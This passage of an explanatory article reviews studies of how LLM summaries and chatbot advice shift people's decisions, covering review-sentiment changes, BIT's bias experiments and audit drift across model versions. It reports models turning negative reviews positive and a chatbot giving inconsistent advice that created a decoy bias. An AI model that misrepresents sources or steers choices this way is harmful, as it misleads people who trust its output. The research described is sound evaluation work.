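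| Model | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Neutral to positive | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 21.2% | 6.9% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

For all four models, the most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary. Some of these changes may come from the labelling, because a review with both praise and complaints gets only one label. A peer reviewer raised this problem. Labelling human-written summaries in the same way would show how large it is.

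To test whether such changes affect decisions, the researchers recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for readers of the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is about 31 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%.

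UC San Diego explains that the researchers behind that figure chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. Those made up only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries in the table, so the figure does not describe the effect of an ordinary summary. If models more often tone down praise, their summaries could reduce sales on average. The participants also stated an intention without spending any money. None of them read a summary written by a person, so the shorter format may account for part of the difference.

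The experiment is also not quite a test of framing, because a summary that turns a complaint into praise is no longer equivalent to the original. It misinforms readers who trust it, and those readers would produce this result even if they had no framing bias.

### Whether people follow biased advice

BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) offers better evidence on advice. BIT, a behavioural research company, gave British and American adults a series of decisions and randomly assigned them either no chatbot or one of three versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The final sample was 3,793 people. The table compares the group without a chatbot with the group that had to consult one before answering.

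| Test | No chatbot | Had to consult chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people keeping a worse meeting room because they had paid more for it | 29 points | 16 points |
| Extra people switching to a less reliable route after bad luck on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
| Shift in the median estimate of daily US births between anchors of 100 and 50,000 | 24,000 | 2,000 |

Advice reduced all three biases. The anchoring index fell from about 0.48 to 0.04. However, a chatbot can supply the correct answer to the anchoring question, about 9,900 births a day, so this result is weak evidence about questions where the model also has to guess.

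In the fourth test, by contrast, the chatbot apparently gave people a bias that they did not show on their own. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one that combined online access with the print edition. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for the same price as the combined subscription. The decoy increased the share choosing the combined subscription only when people had the chatbot. BIT's user testing suggests that inconsistent advice was the reason. When there was no decoy, the chatbot could describe the combined subscription as a trick to make the online one look good. When there was a decoy, it could warn that the decoy pushes people towards the combined subscription and then recommend that subscription as the logical choice.

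Dropouts weaken all of these comparisons. Only 70% of the people who had to consult a chatbot finished, compared with 94% of those without one, and those who stayed with the chatbot may have been more willing to take advice. The groups no longer differed significantly when BIT removed the chatbot and gave everyone new decoy and sunk-cost questions.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) found that participants reported acting on a chatbot's advice when asked two to three weeks after discussing personal issues with it. Those whose chatbot had detailed information about them reported following its advice more often. The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a control group.

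None of these experiments gave people moral advice that favoured inaction. Cheung and colleagues measured models' preference for inaction but did not show the answers to people making decisions. Maier told Dolan that people should not rely uncritically on such advice, because the answers can seem compelling on the surface. BIT came closest to testing its effect, using versions of the trolley and footbridge problems. Among people who saw the trolley problem first, a chatbot that encouraged reflection narrowed the gap between answers to the two problems. The conversation therefore affected moral judgments, but the chatbot was instructed not to recommend an answer.

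A direct test could use pairs from OMIT. Each participant would read one version of a dilemma, along with a model's advice on either that version or its mirror image. If people's decisions followed the advice in both cases, they would be adopting the model's omission bias.

### From audits to ordinary use

Estimating how much wording affects people's decisions through a model's advice requires both an audit, to measure how far wording changes the advice, and a user experiment, to measure how far the advice changes what people do. Suppose that advice to proceed makes an official 30 percentage points more likely to proceed than advice against it. Combined with the 36-point gap in the Waterloo audit, this would make existing policies about 11 points more likely to be kept than identical new ones are to be adopted. The 30-point figure is invented, and BIT's results on subscriptions and Alessa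 and colleagues' results on headsets can't replace it because the stakes and readers were different.

The audit's 36 points may not apply to officials' actual use either, because Wynes and colleagues spread their prompts evenly over trade-offs from 1% to 100%, while officials probably ask about a narrower range and follow up when an answer seems wrong. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. That would give the user more arguments, but, as with the counterargument prompt in OMIT, it might not improve the final recommendation.

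Audits also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an audit of bias in decisions about people three times over 13 months, using 248,400 calls. A model with the same name had a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. Replacements for retired models had the same bias as their predecessors, but its size and form had changed. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. Facchini recommends recording which model version produced each answer and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.
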